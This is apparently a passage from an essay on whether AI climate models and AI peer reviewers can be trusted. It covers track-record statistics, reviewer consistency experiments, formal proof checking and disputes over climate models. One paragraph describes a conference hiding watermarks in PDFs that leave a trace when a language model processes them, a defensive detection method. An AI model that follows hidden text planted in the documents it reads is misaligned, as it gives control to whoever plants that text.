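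Zakharova considers a different objection, that knowing how often AlphaFold is right might not amount to scientific knowledge of any one structure. Similarly, a person who knows that only one lottery ticket in a million wins does not know from this that her own ticket will lose. Zakharova nevertheless concludes that AlphaFold's predictions are scientific knowledge, because they are trustworthy and scientists build on them as they do on other knowledge. She notes that drug researchers commonly put predicted structures straight into further modelling and run laboratory tests much later. The lottery objection matters little to them in practice, because a high probability is enough to decide what to test next. But a water authority choosing which dams to strengthen has no such later test to catch a mistake before it spends the money.

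### How a novice could judge an AI system

Much of this evidence is inaccessible to people outside the field. Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice should decide between two experts who disagree, and proposed five kinds of evidence the novice could use. Suppose the AI climate model projects a fifth more rain in the basin's heaviest winter storms, while a physics-based model projects hardly any change, and the water authority has to decide which to believe.

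Someone choosing between two climate projections could compare the arguments for each. A novice often cannot follow an expert's reasoning, but Goldman suggests that she may still notice whether one side has answers to the other's objections. An AI climate model offers no arguments, so its developers would have to supply them. They can defend the way they tested the model, but may have little to say about why rain increases in its projection. A language model could argue equally fluently for either projection, so its fluency would not be evidence for either. This way of judging experts therefore works only for the people around an AI system and largely fails for the system itself.

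Agreement with other sources can also support trust in an AI model, but only if those sources are more likely to agree when the model is right than when it is wrong. Goldman warns against counting how many experts agree when some merely follow others. Suppose that a second AI model also projects the extra rain. If it had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with the first model whether the first was right or wrong, its agreement adds nothing. If the chance was 90 per cent when the first was right and 30 per cent when it was wrong, agreement triples the odds that the projection is true. Several networks trained on ERA5 may be closer to the first case, because they can share its rainfall errors. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that agreement can have some value even when it is not independent. A follower who chooses carefully whom to follow provides some evidence that the source is good,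 and the same could hold for modellers who chose ERA5 after examining the alternatives. But this is much weaker evidence than agreement between models built from different data.

Appraisal by other experts transfers more easily to models. Human experts are appraised through degrees, prizes and professional standing, and models through published evaluations and intercomparisons by people who know the subject and have their own reputations to protect. These people are the trustworthy researchers whom Ortmann's argument requires. However, an examiner can ask a doctoral candidate to explain her reasoning, while someone appraising an opaque model has to judge it mostly by its results. Much of the appraisal therefore relies on the model's track record again, although expert appraisers are better able to interpret it.

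Goldman also tells the novice to look for interests and biases. A climate model has no interests of its own, but its developers could please a sponsor by choosing the benchmark on which it does best. The authority can ask who paid for the work. A model can also be biased unintentionally. Training that penalises the average squared error tends to produce smooth forecasts that understate extremes, which would be a serious fault in a study of the heaviest rain. Questions about funding would not uncover this fault, so the authority would need advice from someone who knows how to train such models.

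That leaves the track record, which suits machines best. Developers can test a fixed version of the model on thousands of past days that they withheld from training, whereas a hydrologist makes far fewer forecasts and changes her methods over the years. Goldman points out that a novice cannot assess some expert claims when they are made but can easily check them later, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, which anyone can confirm by watching the sky on the day. Nobody can yet check predictions for the winters of the 2060s, so the authority would have to infer the model's success on those winters from its success on other predictions.

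### What a run of successes establishes

Suppose the group decides how large an error counts as a failure, then tests its model on 300 past winter days and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of passing all 300 tests would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. At a true rate of 2 per cent, it would be about 0.2 per cent. The group can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

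More generally, if n independent tests produce no failures, the upper limit p on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p this is close to 3 divided by n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The group would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1 per cent.

The result depends on how the group obtained its 300 days. If they came from only 30 storms, and the model tends to get a whole storm right or wrong, it has passed closer to 30 tests than 300, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. The result also depends on how many versions the developers tried. If they tried twenty, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, they could expect about one to pass every test by luck.

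Above all, the tests must come from the conditions in which people will use the model. Tests on past winters don't meet this requirement if the climate warms. Suppose that one winter day in five in the 2060s is warmer and wetter than any day in the record. The 300 tests limit failures to about 1 per cent on the other four days in five, but they set no limit for the unfamiliar days. The overall failure rate could then be as high as about 21 per cent, which is 1 per cent of the familiar days plus all of the unfamiliar ones. A million more tests on past winters would lower this maximum only to 20 per cent. The heaviest rain, which matters most for the dam, may well fall on the unfamiliar days.

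Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, objects that past success alone, which he calls a "brute inductive" consideration, cannot justify belief in the reliability of a deep-learning model. Scientists do not yet understand when such models will work on new data. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test set but behave very differently in use. Many real quantities also have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, so even a large test set will miss many of them. Scientists could examine a transparent model's assumptions and work out where they stop holding, but they cannot do this with an opaque model.

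Duede argues that scientists' reasons for relying on instruments do not apply to deep-learning models, though a defender of the model might compare the two. A mercury thermometer is reliable because heat makes mercury expand. Once people have established the range in which it works, they can depend on that physical process even without a theory of it, as Galileo did with his lenses. A conventional simulation is reliable because people built it from principles that they can state and justify. A deep-learning model computes a mathematical function that nobody can yet restate as principles, and no comparable physical process ties its output to the world. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, similarly observes that traditional instruments apply a fixed rule, which people calibrate against known standards, while instruments that learn take their rule partly from the training data. Two learning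 instruments can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways.

Duede does not think such a model is like an expert either. A physicist may accept a theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded, but this is sound only because other mathematicians can examine the proof. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them.

The contrast with other scientific tools may be overstated. Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning must rely on conceptual or theoretical resources to get started, and so does not draw conclusions without theory. People who build an AI climate model, for example, use meteorology when they choose humidity and wind as inputs and rainfall as the output. The model therefore has some theoretical support, but this is little reason to expect it to predict the right amount of rain in a hotter atmosphere.

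### Testing in new conditions and limiting the claim

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but denies that a track record alone, or an analogy with instruments or experts, supplies the justification. A reliabilist can agree about the track record, since Durán himself says that reliability is more than a track record and defines it as a propensity to give true results across an appropriate range of cases. A record from one part of that range is good evidence about that part and weaker evidence about the rest.

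Reliabilists therefore respond to the problem of a warmer climate by testing the model outside familiar conditions and claiming no more than the tests support. The rainfall group could train its model on the cooler decades and test it on the warmest recent winters, or try it on basins that are already warmer. It could also check whether the model reproduces a physics-based model's simulation of a warm future, although this would show only that the two models agree. How well AI climate models do on these tests is an empirical question.

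Two medical examples show why anyone who claims that a system is reliable has to state the conditions. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in recommending cancer treatments in the United States, though reporters found that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the judgement of local clinicians. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. He also discusses a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in the care that patients received, whereas physicians tend to assume that such scores are based on everyone receiving the same care. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores, those patients could lose the care that had made the scores accurate.

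Requiring a test for every new condition would be too strict, because no empirical science could meet that standard. Peters points out that induction always carries a risk of error, even in research done entirely by humans. Physics-based models also have to extrapolate to a climate that nobody has observed. Their advantage is that scientists have independent reasons to expect the equations of motion and heat to hold there. Durán's scientific grounding would supply such reasons.

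If the group limits its claim, the water authority, which wants to know about the 2060s, may learn only that the model is reliable up to the warmest winters tested. The group can still offer some support for the projection beyond that point. Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so if the basin warms by two and a half degrees, a rise of nearly a fifth in the heaviest rain is roughly what one would expect from the extra moisture alone. If the network had projected 60 per cent more, the group would need another explanation for the excess. Nobody has to understand the network to follow this argument, and a hydrologist who thinks the storms will shift away from the basin can dispute it on the physics.

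## The view that AI systems should do much of the reviewing

Somebody has to review the paper before a journal publishes it, whether or not the network behind its rainfall projection is reliable. Supporters of the delegation view want AI systems to do much or all of the routine reviewing. They argue that human review is poor and that researchers now write more papers than people can review.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, go further than earlier writers, who they say recommended AI reviews only as a supplement to human ones. Both work at Harvard University, where their institute runs rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review colleagues' drafts before submission. King told Inside Higher Ed that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing. Instead, their judges preferred the AI reviews, and he now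 thinks the service will have to change what it does.

### How far human reviewers agree

Two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, provide the most direct evidence of how much a review's outcome depends on the choice of reviewers. In 2014, two independent committees reviewed the same 166 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Each paper went to two committees, each with its own reviewers and an area chair who ran the discussion and recommended a decision. Neither committee knew that another had the same paper.

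| | 2014 | 2014, by chance | 2021 | 2021, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 37.5% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 75% | 50.6% | 77.3% |

The "by chance" columns give the result to expect if both committees had accepted the same share of papers at random.

The two rows describe the same decisions. In 2021 both committees accepted 99 papers, and only one committee accepted another 203. Counting the 99 papers twice, once for each committee, gives 401 acceptances. In 203 of these, just over half, the other committee rejected the paper. The overall rate of disagreement is lower because it also covers the 462 papers that both committees rejected and 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which the organisers counted as agreement. Without the withdrawn papers, the committees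 disagreed on 26.6 per cent.

If NeurIPS had repeated its review with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The reviewers still did much better than chance, and the result does not mean that half of the accepted papers were bad. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, so many decent papers fall close to the cutoff. When the organisers asked the chairs of disputed papers about the disagreements, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of their answers and said the other committee had been right in only 7 per cent. In some cases, though, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Such cases would best support the argument for AI reviewers, but the experiment does not show how common they were.

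Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, re-examined the 2014 experiment, which they had run, and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. They also followed the papers for seven years and found that rejected papers with higher scores tended to collect more citations, but that accepted papers showed no such relation. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives the correlations as 0.22 for rejected papers and 0.05 for accepted ones, and suggests that the second is so low because accepted papers cover only a narrow range of scores.

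Disagreement among human reviewers is a serious objection to treating acceptance at a leading conference as a measure of a researcher's worth. It is weaker support for delegating reviews to AI systems, because a method can be consistent without being good. A program that accepted only papers with an even number of pages would always reach the same decision on the same paper. Cortes and Lawrence themselves warn against removing the subjective element from reviewing. Supporters of having AI systems take over need to show that these systems find more of the errors that matter than human reviewers do, and no experiment on human disagreement can show that.

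### Delay, unpaid work and volume

Human review is also slow. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, cite a median of 100 to 160 days from submission to publication at major journals including *Nature* and *Science*, although the figure dates from 2016. Nesseler (2026), in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, dislikes what AI reviews may do to research but also finds it unacceptable that authors wait half a year for reports their own AI could have written in seconds. King imagines a review process that takes a week and a half. An AI reviewer would not remove the whole delay, since authors spend part of the time between submission and publication revising their papers.

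Peer review is mostly unpaid. NeurIPS needed more than 8,000 reviewers and 708 area chairs in 2021, and paid none of them. A guest author for The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, writes that reviewers have almost no incentive to review, and that fewer people are qualified to review any given paper as fields split into narrower niches.

The number of papers has grown quickly. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that submissions to ICLR, another machine learning conference, rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. AAAI-26, a general AI conference, sent 22,977 papers for full review. With three reviewers per paper and four hours per review, that would take about 276,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of full-time work. Outside computer science, the peer-review newsletter Scalene reports a 42 per cent rise in submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*.

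There is little evidence that this growth has made decisions more random. Submissions to NeurIPS increased more than fivefold between the two experiments, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that the committees had become less consistent. Huang used public scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree about ICLR papers, and found no robust trend over nine years. Disagreement did rise on one measure, but about two-thirds of the rise came from changes in which papers authors chose to withdraw. Huang's estimates are exploratory, and his method somewhat understated disagreement when he tested it against the 2021 experiment. The conferences seem to have coped so far by recruiting more people, so the argument from volume is mainly about whether they can keep doing so.

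*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) gives a reason to think human reviewers cannot keep up with submissions. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many worthless papers from reaching reviewers. AI systems have made papers easy to write but not much easier to check. Reviewing can keep up only while the effort of checking one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what the community can supply.

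The AI Scientist-v2, a program from Sakana AI that plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results, shows how easy producing papers may become. According to Ma, its developers report that one of its manuscripts scored above the average acceptance threshold for human authors at an ICLR workshop. They had submitted three, and a workshop is easier to get into than the main conference, so this is modest evidence about quality. But such a program can produce papers in large numbers. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the field's main preprint server, stopped taking survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write.

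Some reviewers have already delegated their work to AI without permission. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which detection software classified 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated.

Ma does not think better AI reviewers would solve the problem on their own. Anyone can use a cheap system to flood journals with papers, but a checker has to work through each paper separately. Ma also cites tests in which automated checkers found far too few of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts to serve as a filter. If the best current systems still perform this poorly, a journal that delegated its reviewing to them would process papers faster but let more bad ones through.

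### What a program can check in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, an extreme case of this imbalance. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

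Mathematicians could not read the manuscripts nearly that fast. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

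Mathematics has a way to check AI-produced results that other sciences lack. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in those 700 works came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. To use Lean, someone writes the theorem and every step of the proof in formal language. A program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it, so it works even if the model that produced the proof is opaque.

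Lean checks only the theorem that someone has written down. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems on mathematics, adds the condition that the formal statement must correctly express the problem. Suppose someone tries to prove the famous unsolved conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The statement is now trivial, because every such number is 1 plus another odd number, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

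A formal proof can also differ from the one in the paper. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem may well be correct, but a mathematician who studied the paper would not be studying the argument that the program checked.

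Even so, formal checking allows people to answer for the correctness of arguments they did not produce. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten earlier OpenAI results, each with a Lean proof, and says that OpenAI's staff take responsibility for their correctness, although the model produced the arguments. The staff could reasonably do so without knowing how the model had found them. For the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

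Nobody can check the rainfall projection in this way, because it is true only if the atmosphere behaves as the model predicts, whereas a theorem follows from its axioms whatever the world is like. A program could rerun the group's analysis and check that the numbers match the paper's. It could also recompute the confidence intervals, or test whether the simulated atmosphere wrongly gains or loses water. But it could not determine by following rules whether a pattern learned from past storms will hold in a warmer climate, or whether the rain gauges miss wind-blown snow.

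Ma accepts that science outside mathematics has no formal proofs to check, but hopes to borrow from them by having authors publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper. This would be a diagram of the paper's claims, evidence and assumptions, showing how they support one another. A hydrologist could then find the assumption that the gauges record all the snow, instead of searching the text for it. This would help only if the authors had listed the assumption, and Longino argued that people are badly placed to notice their own assumptions.

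Mathematicians trust Lean because it applies a small set of rules that they understand and accept. An AI reviewer instead gives an opinion, which may be wrong in ways nobody anticipated. A journal therefore needs evidence of how reliable the reviewer is, just as the water authority needs evidence of how reliable the climate model is.

### From feedback to the dossier

Proposals for using AI in peer review differ in how much of the human reviewer's work they replace. In the most cautious, a human still writes the review and an AI comments on it. An AI agent did this at ICLR 2025 in a study of more than 20,000 reviews, and 27 per cent of the reviewers who received its feedback revised their reports. Reviewers can ignore bad suggestions, and they remain responsible for their reports.

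AAAI-26 gave every paper in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Participants rated the AI reviews well on technical points but regarded them as a complement to human review, not a replacement. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a paper with general advice on using AI in peer review, recommends that journals disclose their use of AI, limit it to tasks on which they can validate it, and let authors respond to what it says. Human reviewers would keep responsibility for the final judgement. The aim is to replace hidden use of AI with open use that authors can contest.

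The medical journal *NEJM AI* has a "Fast Track" that uses AI reviews to speed up peer review. Kim and colleagues cite it as one of the trials now under way, but they conclude from their study of AI reviewers that such systems should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

King and Worthington's proposal replaces the most. Some journals could stop using human reviewers routinely, and the author would submit a dossier with three parts:

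- the paper
- an AI review of it, generated with the journal's official prompt
- the author's response to that review

An editor would read the dossier and decide. She could generate another AI review with her own private prompts, and would ask a human specialist only if she thought it necessary. King and Worthington think that, with the right policies, this could improve the editor's job and make it more interesting to the able people who already do it.

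The dossier would give authors criticism in minutes, so they could fix simple mistakes before taking up anyone's time. They would answer the objections in writing, and the editor would see the objections and replies, not just a verdict. Because the editor would also use private prompts, authors would have less reason to prepare only for the official prompt.

The weak point is the decision about when to call a human specialist. Suppose the rainfall group submits a dossier in which the AI review objects to the statistics, and the group answers well. The editor is an atmospheric scientist who has never worked in that basin. Everything in front of her looks settled, so she has no reason to consult the hydrologist who knows about the wind-blown snow that the review missed. A journal could partly guard against this by sending a random sample of dossiers to human specialists and recording how often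 they found a serious problem that the AI had not. This would still require some human review, but it would also produce the evidence that the proposal needs.

The dossier would also leave fewer people responsible for a decision. Two or three specialists and an editor now share that responsibility, however imperfectly, but under this scheme the editor would carry it alone. If the number of papers keeps rising, she would have less time for each one.

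### The rules in force

Current rules do not go nearly as far as King and Worthington suggest, and they vary widely. NeurIPS 2025 prohibited reviewers from using language models for the central tasks of reviewing, while ICLR 2026 let them use one to help write a review. ICLR 2026 also used language models to screen papers before review. In one survey, 56 per cent of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

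ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, had two policies, and authors could choose which they preferred. One allowed reviewers to use a language model to help them understand a paper and polish their text, while the other banned language models entirely. To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers put hidden watermarks in the PDF files, designed to leave a trace in the review if someone gave the file to a language model. They flagged about 1 per cent of all reviews as breaking a ban that the reviewers had explicitly accepted. As a penalty, they rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, without further review.

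The organisers enforced the policy against hundreds of people, so Baumann and colleagues' description of such a policy as impossible to enforce is too strong for this case. But a reviewer who copied out the text without the watermark could have escaped detection, so there were probably more violations than the organisers found. The penalty is also a rare case of reviewers losing something for neglecting their duty. According to the accountability view, only human reviewers can lose something in this way.

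Funders and journal publishers have worried mainly about confidentiality. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques, and the US National Science Foundation barred its reviewers from uploading proposals to generative AI tools it had not approved. Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Hydrology*, and Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature Climate Change*, told reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools. *Should a language model review your paper?* (2026) explains that an author entrusts an unpublished manuscript to one editor, and a reviewer who pastes it into a commercial chatbot breaks that trust.

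Confidentiality is a good reason to stop reviewers from giving papers to AI systems on their own initiative, but it does not rule out every form of delegation. A journal can run a model on its own computers or sign a contract that forbids the supplier to keep the text. Under the dossier scheme, authors would knowingly submit their papers to the official review, so no reviewer would be breaching their confidence.

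### Who would decide what good science is

King himself raised a more basic worry in an interview with Inside Higher Ed, asking, "Should OpenAI and Anthropic be deciding what's good science?" His own study used models from both companies. Anthropic's wrote the AI reviews, and OpenAI's judged them.

A journal would have some control because it would write the official prompt, which could tell the model to check for independent rainfall data, for example, or to take negative results seriously. But a prompt cannot specify everything. The model's judgements about whether a weakness is fatal or minor, or whether an unusual idea deserves a hearing, also depend on its training, which the company chose. The company may also replace the model with a new version that produces harsher or milder reviews from the same prompt, without the journal or its authors knowing why.

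This conflicts with Longino's requirement that a community share public standards which it can criticise and change. Climate scientists who thought an AI reviewer undervalued field measurements would have to persuade a company outside their field that does not publish its reasons. The company may also have an interest in the result. OpenAI now publishes research by its own models, and if journals used those models as reviewers, OpenAI could supply both the author and the reviewer of the same paper.

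Journals could reduce this dependence by using models whose weights anyone can download and keep, or by comparing reviews from several companies' models. They would still set policy by choosing what the reviewer should look for. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) points out that this is true even if the AI only tells human reviewers which checks a paper has passed. Authors will do more of what the checks reward and less of what they ignore, such as better theory or exploratory work. Human reviewers also create incentives, but these vary across thousands of reviewers, while one official prompt would push every author in the same direction. King and Worthington acknowledge that AI reviews might make science more uniform, and say they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to them.

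## How climate scientists criticise physics-based models

Climate scientists also correct one another outside journal review, and two of their best-documented disputes took place mostly after publication. In the 1990s, satellite data seemed to contradict the models until critics found errors in how the data had been processed. Around 2020, several new models warmed more than other evidence supported, and climate scientists declined to take their projections at face value. Critics made these corrections even though nobody fully understands a physics-based model. Without human criticism, such corrections would have to come from somewhere else.

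### Approximation and tuning

A physics-based climate model can involve several million lines of code (Jebeile and Crucifix 2020, *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*). The same algorithm can often give different results with a different programming language or a different compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). So even the part of a model that comes from textbook physics includes programming choices that the physics doesn't settle.

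Modellers make further choices when they tune a model. Its parametrizations contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as how readily cloud droplets merge into rain, and modellers adjust these until the simulated climate resembles the observed one. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) reports that tuning was opaque and little discussed until fairly recently. Each group tunes its models somewhat differently, and knowledge of how a particular model was tuned largely stays at the institution that built it.

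A tuned model may match observations for the wrong reasons. If its clouds reflect too much sunlight and its land surface absorbs too much, the two errors can cancel in today's climate but not in a warmer one. O'Loughlin also cites a subtler worry from the philosopher Wendy Parker, that modellers know the temperature record and so may favour design choices they expect to reproduce it, even if they never formally tune the model to it.

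### Can anyone trace an error to its source?

The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that it is hard to trace a climate model's errors to any one part of the model. A climate model consists of modules for the atmosphere, ocean, clouds and so on, which interact at every step of a run. Testing a cloud module alone therefore does not show how it will behave in the full model, and if the full model goes wrong, the fault could lie in the cloud module, the chemistry module, or the interaction between them. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity".

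Climate models are also hard to analyse because of how their code developed. Programmers use kludges, inelegant fixes that improve the current version of a model but may not suit later ones. Kludges become hard to remove once other components depend on them. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that scientists can test only the whole model and lack "analytic understanding" of it, meaning that they cannot say how much each component contributes to a success or failure.

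Climate scientists drew their evidence from model intercomparisons. Early ones were small and informal. At a conference in Washington in 1978, scientists compared individual complex models with one or two simpler ones. Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling" there, which was that anyone who wants to understand cause and effect should change only one thing in a model at a time. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began in 1989, included 31 modelling groups, nearly the whole field. They ran their models with the same observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, and submitted the same variables in the same format. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) then compared models that also simulate the ocean, and such exercises now involve around 100 models. There is also a recent intercomparison for AI climate models, AIMIP.

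AMIP's organisers had hoped to trace each model's errors to particular components. Lenhard and Winsberg noted that a 1998 review of the project left some errors unexplained, and that this aim had almost disappeared from the plans for CMIP's third phase.

O'Loughlin replies that the argument is about single models, but the examples given as evidence involve dozens at once. AMIP's models differed in so many ways that nobody could apply Schneider's rule, and the people who understood each model worked at different institutions. Diagnosis could have been difficult for these reasons even if every group had understood its own model perfectly. O'Loughlin also finds the notion of analytic understanding unclear, since a sceptic can always ask whether the cause scientists identify accounts for all of the error or only half.

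Climate scientists have identified quite a few weaknesses in physics-based models. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) led to 26 diagnostic subprojects, and in one of them Gleckler and colleagues calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry to be consistent with each of 15 atmospheric models. For some models, the heat flowed north across much of the southern hemisphere, when it should flow towards the South Pole. Earlier work had made the researchers suspect the simulated clouds, so they compared the clouds' effect on radiation in the models with observations and found large differences. When they repeated the calculation with corrections from the observed values, the heat no longer flowed the wrong way. This identified a common weakness, though not the faulty lines of code in any one model.

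Scientists can investigate a single model's errors by running it repeatedly. When scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research gave a model new emissions data, its surface temperatures came out too high. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the change mainly to the components that produce clouds.

Lenhard and Winsberg could still say that the cloud components caused the problem only in combination with the rest of the model. That may be true, but a modeller who knows which component to change can repair the model without knowing exactly how much each one contributed. Physics-based models help her identify that component because their components represent processes, such as cloud formation, that scientists can also study in other ways.

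### Fit for a purpose

Every climate model is false in some respects, so finding another error does not by itself show that people should stop using it. Parker argues that people should ask whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to machine learning models in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* They say that abstract measures of accuracy are not enough to judge a model's value. For instance, a model that gives only daily values may be no use for forecasting wind power.

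The purpose has to be specific enough to test, such as "estimating global warming by 2100 to within half a degree" rather than "projecting the climate". According to Parker, adequacy also depends on who will use the model, how, and in what circumstances. A model with cells 100 kilometres across might be adequate for a government setting a national emissions target but not for a water authority whose whole river basin could fit inside one cell.

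If a group tunes its model until it reproduces the global warming of the twentieth century, the match is weak evidence that the model is adequate for projecting the twenty-first, because the group would have obtained it whether or not the model was adequate. A match with the temperatures of the last ice age, which nobody used in tuning, would be better evidence. A program can calculate how closely a model fits either record, but somebody has to argue that the fit is relevant to the model's purpose, and a critic can accept the calculation and still dispute that argument.

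### The satellite temperature dispute

In 1990 Roy Spencer of NASA and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville published a new global temperature record based on satellite measurements. Since late 1978, weather satellites had measured microwaves emitted by oxygen in the air, and the strength of these microwaves depends on the air's temperature. For 1979 to 1995, the satellite record showed the lower troposphere, the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere, cooling by 0.05 °C per decade, while surface thermometers showed warming of about 0.13 °C per decade.

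This was a serious problem for the models. In their simulations, greenhouse gases warm the troposphere as well as the surface. In the tropics the troposphere warms more than the surface, because moist air rises and releases heat when its water vapour condenses. Many people who doubted that greenhouse gases were causing dangerous warming cited the satellite record as proof that the models were wrong, and measurements from weather balloons seemed to support their argument.

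In 1998, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel of Remote Sensing Systems found a first error in Spencer and Christy's estimates of lower-troposphere temperature. Spencer and Christy had compared the instrument's view almost straight down with its view at a slant. But the satellites were slowly losing height, which altered the slanted view and produced a false cooling. Wentz and Schabel corrected for this and got a warming of 0.07 °C per decade. Spencer and Christy accepted the effect but reported other corrections that offset much of it, including one for changes in the instrument's temperature.

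The dispute therefore continued until 2005, when Carl Mears and Wentz found a second error. The time of day at which the satellites passed over a given place also drifted. A satellite that passes slightly later in the afternoon each year measures cooler air even if the climate has not changed. Spencer and Christy had corrected for this drift, but their correction had the wrong sign in the tropics. They acknowledged the mistake, and their global trend rose from about 0.09 to 0.12 °C per decade. Mears and Wentz's estimate was about 0.19 °C.

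The balloon records also had a fault. In the same year, Steven Sherwood, John Lanzante and Cathryn Meyer compared daytime and night-time readings and found that the daytime ones had cooled relative to the night-time ones since the 1970s. The sun had warmed the older instruments, and as designs and corrections improved, this error shrank, making the air appear to cool. The balloons and satellites had agreed partly because separate errors biased both in the same direction.

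Comparing the numbers revealed the disagreement but did not show whether the models, the satellites or the thermometers were wrong. To find out, Wentz and his colleagues had to propose physical causes. Spencer and Christy then had to check these causes, and at different times they conceded or produced a competing effect. An AI model trained on the uncorrected satellite record and tested on withheld months of the same record could have scored very well while reproducing the false cooling.

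The corrections only partly vindicated the models. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, concluded with medium confidence that models still overestimated warming in the upper tropical troposphere by at least 0.1 °C per decade over 1979 to 2014, partly because the simulated sea surface warmed too much. Christy had argued for years that the models had this problem. Errors in his early record had favoured his doubts about the models, but climate scientists would have lost a useful critic if they had stopped listening to him.

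### The hot models

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface eventually warms after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. It ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the models of CMIP's fifth phase, and from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in the first results from the sixth phase, CMIP6. Mark Zelinka and colleagues reported in 2020 that 10 of the 27 CMIP6 models they examined exceeded 4.5 °C, which had been the top of the IPCC's likely range. They traced the higher sensitivity mainly to low clouds outside the tropics, which shrank or became less reflective in the new models as the climate warmed and so let in more sunlight.

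The models might have been right. Their developers had improved how they represented clouds, and agreement with an older range is not in itself a virtue. Other scientists therefore looked for evidence that did not come from the same simulations:

- Sherwood and 24 colleagues combined studies of individual processes, warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. They put sensitivity between 2.6 and 3.9 °C with a probability of about two-thirds.
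- Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues found that models with high future warming tended to exaggerate the warming observed since the early 1980s.
- Jiang Zhu and colleagues used CESM2, a model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research with a sensitivity above 5 °C, to simulate the last ice age. It made the world more than 11 °C colder than before industrialisation, while evidence from sediments and ice suggests about 6 °C.

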